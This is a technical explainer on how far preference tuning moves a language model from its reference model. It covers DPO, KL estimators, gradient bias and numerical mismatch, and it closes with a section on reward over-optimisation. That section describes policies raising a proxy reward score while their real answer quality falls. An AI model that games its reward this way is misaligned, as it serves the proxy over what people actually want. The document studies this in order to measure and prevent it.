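# Measuring how far preference tuning moves a language model from its reference model

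## Log-probabilities, reference models and measures of divergence

Preference tuning comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to predict text and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate given responses. Developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, have people or other models mark the better one, and train the model towards answers of the preferred kind. This changes the probabilities the model gives to words, and can do so even in kinds of text that the preference pairs don't contain. Developers therefore compare the model in training, called the policy (a term from reinforcement learning), with the reference model, a frozen copy usually made when preference tuning began. Drift is any measured change in the policy's output probabilities relative to the reference model.

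Preference tuning has to cause some drift from the reference model, because a policy that hasn't changed has learned nothing. Developers want to know when drift means that the training objective has become unstable or that tuning is damaging the model's general behaviour. Several measures of drift exist, but they weigh the same changes very differently, and published figures often have the same name but different definitions.

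### Tokens and responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the response, and repeats until it draws a special token that ends the response.

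The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, write it out with the end token as the last factor. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that position, and $|y|$ the number of tokens. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, measured in nats. A token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of about −0.69, one with probability 0.01 has about −4.6, and one with probability 1 has 0. Which tokens to include in the sum of log-probabilities is a matter of convention. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026)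 includes the end token but excludes the prompt and the padding, which is filler added to make the sequences in a batch equally long. Including the end token can change the sum considerably for a five-token answer.

Each token's log-probability is at most zero, so the total tends to fall as responses get longer. Suppose one response has ten tokens at −0.5 nats each and another has a hundred tokens at −0.2. The totals are −5 and −20, so the model is about three million times more likely to produce the exact short response than the exact long one. But the long response has the higher average log-probability per token, so its tokens are typically more predictable.

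Measured drift also depends on response length. The log-ratio of a token or response is the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's. If tuning raises the log-probability of every token in a response by 0.05 nats, the log-ratio is 1 nat for a 20-token response and 20 nats for a 400-token response, even though the change per token is the same.

### The penalised objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people prefer, and then trains the policy to score well on it. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for drift:

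$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which in this direction is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy. The coefficient $\beta$ (beta) is the amount subtracted from the reward for each nat of divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring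 answers.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that token-level implementations give the reward once, at the end of the response, but apply a penalty to each token equal to beta times that token's log-ratio. A single token's penalty is negative when the policy gives the token less probability than the reference model does. Only the exact average over the policy's own samples is guaranteed not to be negative.

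The penalty is older than RLHF for language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for departing from a prior policy. They froze a network trained on existing data and tuned a copy of it, rewarding melodies for following rules of music theory and molecules for having drug-like properties. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with rewards learned from human judgments. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the penalised objective as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence, and remarks that few people understood the motivation for the penalty even after RLHF had become popular.

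Beta does not measure drift, though papers sometimes imply that it does. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same beta but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, which made the runs hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted beta during training to reach a chosen KL.

### How DPO turns a log-ratio into a reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

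$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one again. Lambert derives this in *Lecture 6* by dividing the objective by beta and flipping its sign, which leaves the KL divergence between the policy and the reweighted reference model, plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is the reweighted reference model. A smaller beta makes the reweighting stronger. If one response has a reward 0.2 higher than another, the reweighting multiplies its odds against the other by 1.2 at a beta of 1 and by 7.4 at a beta of 0.1.

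Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

They then put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It takes the probability that people prefer one response to another to be $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rewards and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model and no sampling:

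$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The average runs over preference pairs, where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. A response's implicit reward is beta times its log-ratio, and the margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. At a margin of 2 the loss is about 0.13. The gradient weights each pair by $\sigma$ of minus the margin, so a pair's weight is 0.5 at the start and about 0.12 once its margin reaches 2. The loss depends only on the margin, so implicit rewards of +1 for the chosen response and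 −1 for the rejected one give the same loss as −3 and −5.

DPO's loss contains a log-ratio, but DPO never samples from the policy or computes the KL that the RLHF objective penalises. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that the constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during training. They also note that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated where the reference model gives a response very little probability. For example, if tuning raises a response's probability from $e^{-200}$ to $e^{-190}$, its log-ratio is 10 nats, even though neither model will ever write it.

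A log-ratio also measures only how far a probability has moved from the reference model's, not its current value. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) examined training pairs for which the DPO-trained model's implicit reward ranked the chosen response above the rejected one. In almost half of these pairs, the model still gave the chosen response a lower average log-probability.

### Whether to divide by length

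Meng and colleagues concluded that training should use the average log-probability. Their objective, SimPO, uses this average without a reference model. When they removed the division by length, their Mistral 7B model's length-corrected win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model began to produce long, repetitive text.

That result does not transfer directly to DPO, because the reference model's log-probability also falls with length, and subtracting it removes some but not all of the length effect. The SimPO paper's correlations between average log-probability and response length fit this account: 0.82 for SimPO without division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model of that name, uses the mean log-ratio in its DPO loss because, it argues, sums make the margin partly reflect length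 when the two responses in a pair differ in length.

The evidence on dividing by length is mixed. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) tested it in a DPO variant that weights tokens unequally, and scores on two chat benchmarks dropped significantly. The paper notes that dividing by length amounts to lowering beta, and attributes the drop to an objective that favours reward per token over total reward.

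Values of beta from summed and averaged losses are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly across papers. *Limite 1B* uses a beta of 5 with averaged log-ratios, while *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* uses 0.05 with summed log-ratios. The two settings are equivalent when both responses in a pair are 100 tokens long. When the second paper switches to averages, it converts beta by multiplying it by a typical response length from the training data.

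### Measures of divergence

A log-ratio compares the two models' probabilities for a single token or response. Comparing the models at a position in the text requires a measure over the whole vocabulary. Let $p(v)$ be the policy's probability for token $v$ at that position and $q(v)$ the reference model's.

Reverse KL is $\sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$. It weights each token's log-ratio by the policy's probability, $p(v)$, so it is large when the policy assigns high probability to a token that has a low probability, $q(v)$, under the reference model. A token whose probability the policy has reduced to nearly zero contributes almost nothing.

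Forward KL, $\sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$, weights each token's log-ratio by its probability under the reference model, $q(v)$. It grows without limit as the policy's probability for a token, $p(v)$, approaches zero, provided the reference model still gives that token nonzero probability. This makes it a natural candidate for predicting forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning.

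Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both models with their midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$ and averages $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$. It is the same in both directions and cannot exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. A token that either model has dropped adds to the divergence, but the bound keeps it from dominating the total.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|$, and runs from 0 to 1. It measures how much probability has moved from some tokens to others. A token that falls from 0.01 to one in a million adds only slightly more than one that falls from 0.01 to 0.001. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, in either direction.

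The change in a token's rank is the difference between its positions when the vocabulary is sorted by probability under each model. It depends only on the order of the tokens. If two tokens go from probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the top token changes even though only 0.02 of the probability has moved. If they go to 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the ranks stay the same. The first change matters more when a program always takes the most probable token, and the second matters more when it samples.

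A vocabulary of three tokens shows how far the measures can part. Say the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the policy gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Token C has not moved and contributes nothing to either KL. Reverse KL is $0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.7} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.2}$, which is −0.2238 + 0.4581, or 0.234 nats. Forward KL is $0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.5}$, which is 0.3917 − 0.1833, or about 0.208. Now let the policy abandon C and hand its probability to B:

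| Policy's probabilities for A, B, C | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.234 | 0.208 | 0.054 | 0.300 |
| 0.4, 0.599, 0.001 | 0.429 | 0.633 | 0.105 | 0.399 |
| 0.4, 0.599999, 0.000001 | 0.435 | 1.323 | 0.108 | 0.400 |

Between the last two rows, C becomes a thousand times less likely under the policy. Forward KL more than doubles, rising by about 0.23 nats for each factor of ten, while the other measures hardly change. The ranking is the same in all three rows, with B having moved above A and C last. Reverse KL is also insensitive to some changes and very sensitive to others. If the reference model had given C a probability of one in a million and the policy had given it 0.1, that token alone would have added 1.15 nats to reverse KL.

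For whole responses, the KL divergence is a sum over every possible string. There are infinitely many strings, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples. The response-level reverse KL equals the sum of the next-token reverse KLs along the response, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. For example, an average of 0.234 nats at each of 100 positions gives 23.4 nats for the response.

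### What a drift figure depends on

Every measurement of drift depends on five choices: the reference model, the text, the prompts, the direction of the divergence, and whether drift is measured per token or per response.

The reference model differs between methods and can change during training. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model that produced the preference data when they have it. Otherwise, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference, so changes from that step do not count as drift. Ziegler and colleagues sharpened their reference model before training, dividing its logits by a temperature of 0.7 in the style tasks, and measured KL from the sharpened version. Some iterative methods replace the reference with the latest policy in every round, so the measured divergence restarts at zero and excludes drift from earlier rounds.

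The choice of whose text to measure on probably causes the most confusion. Meng and colleagues report a "KL divergence" for DPO and SimPO on chosen responses from a held-out dataset. The policy did not sample those responses, so the figure is not the KL in the RLHF objective and may not rise and fall with it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that if SFT on the chosen responses produced the reference model, those responses resemble its own samples, and the average log-ratio on them is roughly minus the forward KL. The average should therefore be negative and fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. The approximation is worse when the chosen responses are less like the reference model's samples, as they would be if the preference pairs came from an unrelated source.

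The choice of text can greatly affect what is measured. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found little or no correlation between DPO's implicit reward and answer length on answers from the preference dataset. On answers written by the trained policy, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the reward, although the formula and the models were the same. Someone who monitored training on the dataset alone would have missed the effect.

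The usual figure is an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts are used. If nine prompts each show 1 nat of drift and a tenth shows 91, the average is 10, although no prompt shows drift close to that. An average over chat prompts from the preference data does not measure drift on code, translation or anything else those prompts leave out.

"KL from the reference model" can refer to either direction of the KL divergence. In RLHF papers, it nearly always means reverse KL, with the policy written first.

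In one experiment with 24-token continuations, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL of 8 nats per continuation, or a third of a nat per token. Over a 400-token answer, 8 nats would be 0.02 per token, a much smaller change. Tuning can also change response length. In one DPO run, Park and colleagues saw answers grow to almost twice the SFT model's length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Such growth can double the KL per response without changing the KL per token. Length is still a poor substitute for measuring KL. When Park and colleagues added a length penalty, runs with a low beta matched the answer lengths of runs at a beta of 0.5 but ended significantly further from the reference model.

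## Estimating KL divergence from samples during training

The exact KL divergence over whole responses is a sum over infinitely many strings, so it can't be computed by direct summation. Amini and colleagues see no reason to expect a shortcut for neural networks, since the problem is already hard for some much simpler language models. Training programs instead sample responses from the policy, compute each token's log-probability under the policy and the reference model, and average a function of the two. The choice of function determines how noisy the estimate is, and also affects what the policy learns if the function serves as the penalty.

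### K1, K2 and K3

Three functions are in common use, and all go back to a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*. For a token sampled from the policy, let $\rho$ be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Then

$$K_1 = -\log \rho, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log \rho)^2, \qquad K_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

K1 is the token's log-ratio, so its average over the policy's samples is the reverse KL by definition. K3 adds $\rho - 1$ to K1. This term averages zero because weighting $\rho$ by the policy's probabilities gives the reference model's probabilities, which sum to one. K3 therefore has the same average as K1, and it is never negative because $\log \rho$ never exceeds $\rho - 1$. K2 is also never negative, but its average only approximates the KL, and the approximation is close only while the two models are similar.

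In the three-token example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the policy gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1:

| Sampled token | Policy's probability | $\rho$ | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.560 | 0.157 | 0.190 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.916 | 0.420 | 0.316 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.234 | 0.273 | 0.234 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.700 | 0.154 | 0.098 |

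K1 is negative whenever the program samples A, which happens 40% of the time. K3 has the same average but a seventh of the standard deviation. Reaching a standard error of 0.01 nats takes about 4,900 sampled tokens with K1 and fewer than 100 with K3.

K3 loses this advantage when the policy gives almost no probability to a token that is still likely under the reference model. Suppose the policy's probability for C falls to one in a million and B's probability rises by the same amount. The reverse KL is then 0.435. K3 is about 100,000 for C, so C contributes 0.1 to K3's expected value. A sample of a few thousand tokens will almost certainly miss C and give an estimate near 0.335. If C appears once in 10,000 tokens, the estimate jumps by 10 nats. The K1 estimate barely changes when C appears, because K1 is only −11.5 for that token.

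Published tests of K3 disagree in a way that fits this arithmetic. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) found K3 more accurate than K1 in a small simulation. Amini and colleagues found the reverse on a GPT-2 model tuned with DPO to write positive film reviews. They drew 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, K1 gave a KL of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while K3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The worst errors came from negative reviews, which were likely under the original model but which the tuned model almost never wrote. Amini and colleagues attribute K3's low average to numerical instability, though samples that miss the rarest responses would lower it too. They applied K3 to whole responses, where $\rho$ is a product over all the tokens and can become very large. Training programs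 usually apply K3 token by token, which should make the problem milder.

All of this assumes that the policy generated the text. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source, K3 is still non-negative but estimates neither direction of KL. If the reference model generates the tokens in the example, K3 averages 0.197, while the reverse KL is 0.234 and the forward KL is 0.208. The warning also applies to K3 computed on the chosen responses in a preference dataset.

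### The Rao-Blackwell estimator

K1, K2 and K3 use only the probabilities of the sampled token, although the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The estimator from Amini and colleagues also samples a response from the policy, but it computes the exact next-token KL over the whole vocabulary at each position and adds these values along the response. In the three-token example, it gives 0.234 whichever token is sampled.

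The name comes from the Rao-Blackwell theorem. Replacing part of an unbiased estimator with that part's average, given what is already known, keeps the estimator unbiased and cannot increase its variance. Here, what is already known is the text so far. Some noise remains because different sampled responses have different prefixes. The total can't be negative because every term is a KL divergence.

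On the film-review model, the estimator gave the same 6.76 nats as K1 and cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as doubling the number of samples would. The extra arithmetic is small compared with running the model, but it requires both models' probabilities for the full vocabulary at every position.

Amini and colleagues derived a matching Rao-Blackwell estimator of the gradient and used it in RLHF on the same film-review task. Across five runs with each method, reward and KL varied much less with this estimator than with the standard one. They then trained 18 models with each method at betas from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% came from the Rao-Blackwell method. The model was small and the task easy, but the results suggest that noise in the KL term can itself make RLHF less reliable.

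### Why an unbiased estimate can give a biased gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. An estimator $k(y)$ that has the right average doesn't necessarily supply it. Changing the parameters changes both the value of $k$ on each response and how often the policy writes that response. The product rule gives one term for each:

$$\nabla \sum_y \pi(y)\,k(y) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla k(y)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[k(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

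A program that adds $k$ to the loss and differentiates gets only the first term, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled text as fixed. A program that subtracts $k$ from the reward gets only the second, because the reinforcement learning update multiplies each reward by $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ and treats the reward as a constant. For a single token, the results are:

- **K1 in the loss** has no effect on average. Its gradient is $\nabla \log \pi$, and the average of that over the policy's samples is the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is always one. The penalty adds noise and no restraint.
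- **K1 in the reward** gives exactly the gradient of reverse KL, since the term it leaves out is the one that averages zero.
- **K2 in the loss** also gives the gradient of reverse KL, as Tang and Munos point out, even though K2 is a biased estimate of the value.
- **K3 in the loss** gives $(1-\rho)\nabla \log \pi$. The factor $\rho$ turns an average over the policy's samples into one over the reference model's, and the result is the gradient of forward KL.
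- **K3 in the reward** gives the gradient of reverse KL minus the gradient of forward KL.

The last case is worse than it may look. Take the policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.599 and 0.001, where the reference model has 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows how hard each penalty pushes each token's score before the softmax, on average and with beta set to 1:

| Penalty | A | B | C |
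|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL, K1 in the reward, or K2 in the loss | +0.395 | −0.400 | +0.005 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | +0.300 | −0.399 | +0.099 |
| K3 in the reward | +0.095 | −0.001 | −0.094 |

Using K3 in the reward barely discourages B, which the policy overuses, and further lowers the probability of C, which the policy has already almost dropped. K3 is 94 on the rare occasions when the policy writes C, so the update penalizes C heavily. Using K3 in the loss instead raises C's probability, much more strongly than reverse KL would.

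In a response of many tokens, an early token changes the text that all later tokens depend on. If one token switches an answer into another language, the log-ratios of the next hundred tokens may all be large, and the full gradient includes the switch's effect on them. Penalties computed token by token in the loss omit this effect. K2 in the loss therefore gives the exact gradient for a one-token response but only part of it for a longer one. K1 in the reward still gives the correct gradient as long as each token's update includes the log-ratios of the tokens after it.

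Using K3 in the loss is very common. It is part of the original version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others. Tang and Munos also found penalties of this kind in popular open-source libraries. A GRPO run can therefore log a sound estimate of reverse KL while its penalty limits something closer to forward KL.

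*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) corrects the gradient of K3 by multiplying K3 by the policy's probability divided by a frozen copy of that probability. This factor equals one, so K3's value doesn't change, but differentiating the factor restores the missing term. The gradient is then correct at each token, though the effect on later tokens still needs separate treatment.

### *A Comedy of Estimators*

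In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested K1 and K3, each in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and rewarded correct final answers. They set beta to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1 and used the starting model as the reference. The experiment used no preference data or learned reward model, so its results carry over to RLHF only as far as the mathematics of the penalty does.

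Training was stable with K1 in the reward. With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every beta except 0.1, and Qwen was unstable at a beta of 1. For Qwen at 0.1, the paper's text contradicts a figure caption. The stable runs with K1 in the loss performed about as well as runs without a penalty, as the theory predicts. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every beta on both models.

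Training with K3 in the loss was stable but produced lower scores than training with K1 in the reward. At a beta of 0.05, Qwen's scores with K1 in the reward were on average 6% higher, in relative terms, on two mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's scores were 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on the science questions. Results from two models are not enough to conclude that the correct gradient especially protects abilities outside the training domain.

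The best evidence that the gradient is responsible comes from a smaller experiment on Qwen. Adding an estimator to both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the product rule, so the gradient should be right even with K3. Shah and colleagues tried this for 150 steps at a beta of 0.1. The model trained well with K3 in both places, although training had collapsed with K3 in the reward alone. Using K3 in both places also beat using it only in the loss on all the tests.

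Shah and colleagues computed the forward KL from the reference model at several checkpoints, on mathematics problems and biology questions. The model trained with K3 in the loss had a lower KL but scored worse, so measured drift did not explain the difference in scores.

Lower betas generally gave higher scores. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run without any penalty did best, so the results don't show that a penalty is always worth having.

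The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where one copy of the model generates responses while another is several updates ahead. None of the four combinations gives an unbiased gradient there, since the responses come from an outdated policy. Shah and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model on Countdown, a number puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 and a beta of 0.005. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss, but unstable with the other two combinations and with no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at asynchrony level 10, and K1 in the reward again scored higher than K3 in the loss.

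However, including K1 in the reward isn't safe with every algorithm. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, put the KL penalty in the reward under standard GRPO, and training collapsed on all three Qwen3 models they tested, from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. GRPO normalises each response's reward by subtracting the mean for that prompt's responses and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose four answers are all correct and their KL penalties are 0.01, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.03. Their normalised scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two were right and two wrong. The algorithms in Shah and colleagues' experiments don't divide by the standard deviation, which may be why their training didn't collapse.

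Yao and colleagues instead normalise only the task reward, then for each token subtract beta times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. With this method, the largest model solved 64% of the problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics contest at least once in 16 attempts, against 51% with the penalty in the loss. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the penalty in the loss scored higher, 47% against 41%, even though their method has the correct gradient.

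### When the same weights give different log-probabilities

All the estimators so far assume exact log-probabilities, but the computed values contain numerical error. Reinforcement learning systems usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights.

Computers round after each arithmetic step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) lists three differences between the programs: the order in which they add attention terms, the precision at which they store intermediate results, and how they merge several operations into one. The rounding errors then pass through dozens of layers.

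The number format strongly affects how closely the log-probabilities computed during generation and training agree. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, can't represent any number between 1 and about 1.008. FP16 uses more of its 16 bits for precision, and its next number after 1 is about 1.001. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated answers to mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then scored them again in the training program with the same weights. The gap between the two log-probabilities of a whole response was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16, and in BF16 it grew with the length of the response. The model's benchmark scores were much the same in both formats, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the problem.

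The model's architecture matters as well. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks a token passes through. They recorded the log-probabilities of the 256 most likely tokens at 6,000 positions:

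| Gap between the two programs | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation (nats) | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| Share of gaps above 0.5 nats | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Largest gap (nats) | 1.00 | 10.47 |

The choice of subnetworks explains only part of the difference. At positions where both programs used the same subnetworks in every layer, the standard deviation was still 0.240.

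These numerical errors limit how small a shift can be detected in an individual token. An apparent shift of 0.3 nats is larger than 99% of the errors on the dense model, but within one standard deviation of the errors on the mixture-of-experts model. The errors are much smaller where the model is confident. For tokens that the mixture-of-experts model generated, the typical error was 0.115 nats when the token's probability was below 0.5, and 0.00001 nats when it was above 0.999.

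Small errors can also add up to a noticeable KL. If the programs' log-probabilities differed by 0.1 nats at every token, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other, K2 and K3 would both be about 0.005 nats per token. Over a 400-token answer, that is 2 nats of apparent drift with no change in the weights. Real totals should usually be lower, because models are nearly certain of many of their tokens.

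The mismatch can also destabilise training. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares vLLM, a standard inference program, with one whose log-probabilities exactly match the training program's. The runs used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and were intended to differ only in the mismatch. With vLLM, the model improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the matching program, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753.

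The same paper describes a training failure that KL estimates did not reveal. In a GRPO run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 during the first 650 steps, while K1 and K3 stayed almost flat. These estimates compared the current policy with the recent snapshot that had generated the text, so they measured movement per update rather than drift from a frozen reference. The training program computed both log-probabilities, so the estimates also excluded its disagreement with vLLM. In another run, the snapshot's log-probabilities came from vLLM, and both estimates rose noticeably as performance declined.

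Tracking the mismatch itself may give earlier warning. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, every algorithm that collapsed had first shown a growing gap between the two programs' probabilities. Some tokens had a probability near 1 in one program and near 0 in the other. Like the other studies of the mismatch, this one used reinforcement learning on mathematics, and none of these studies tested whether the warning works in preference tuning.

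To separate numerical error from drift, it helps to split the log-ratio into two parts. Suppose a developer takes the policy's log-probability from the inference program and the reference model's from the training program. Then

$$\log \pi^{\mathrm{inf}} - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\mathrm{train}} = \big(\log \pi^{\mathrm{inf}} - \log \pi^{\mathrm{train}}\big) + \big(\log \pi^{\mathrm{train}} - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\mathrm{train}}\big)$$

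The first bracket is numerical error, because it compares one set of weights in two programs, while the second is drift plus any remaining rounding noise, because it compares two sets of weights in one program. Developers can measure both brackets by scoring the sampled text again in the training program with the policy and with the reference model. The precision and batch size should be the same for both models, because even a single program can give slightly different results when the batch size changes. Qi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens, because other settings change the distribution the text is drawn from.

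Measuring KL divergence before the first update gives the error floor, because the policy and the reference model are still identical and any measured difference is error. The floor can rise during training, so a later checkpoint needs its own check, which compares the scores from both programs using the same weights.

DPO avoids most of this problem because the training program usually scores both models on fixed text. The error can return if a developer computes the reference model's log-probabilities in advance with other software, or loads the model at a different precision. In one DPO study, margins measured at 4-bit precision differed from those measured at 16-bit.

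## Answer quality as KL from the reference model grows

An accurate KL estimate shows how far the policy has drifted from the reference model, but not whether its answers have become better or worse. Researchers who measure answer quality at many values of KL usually find that it rises at first and then falls as KL grows. They call the fall over-optimisation, because the policy keeps improving on the score it is trained to raise while its answers get worse by the standard that the score was meant to represent.

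### Proxy and gold reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the best-known measurements of how answer quality changes as KL grows, using models from the GPT-3 series. Because collecting enough human judgments would have been very expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the resulting answers with both models. The experiments treat the gold score as true quality, so they don't measure any gap between the gold model and what people want.

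They optimised using either reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF, or best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the initial model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, without changing the model's weights.

One example question is what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the highest-scoring of 10 answers was a sponge, which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic (the highest-scoring of 30,000 answers was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55), and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

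### The KL of best-of-n sampling

For best-of-n sampling, the KL from the initial model depends only on n:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

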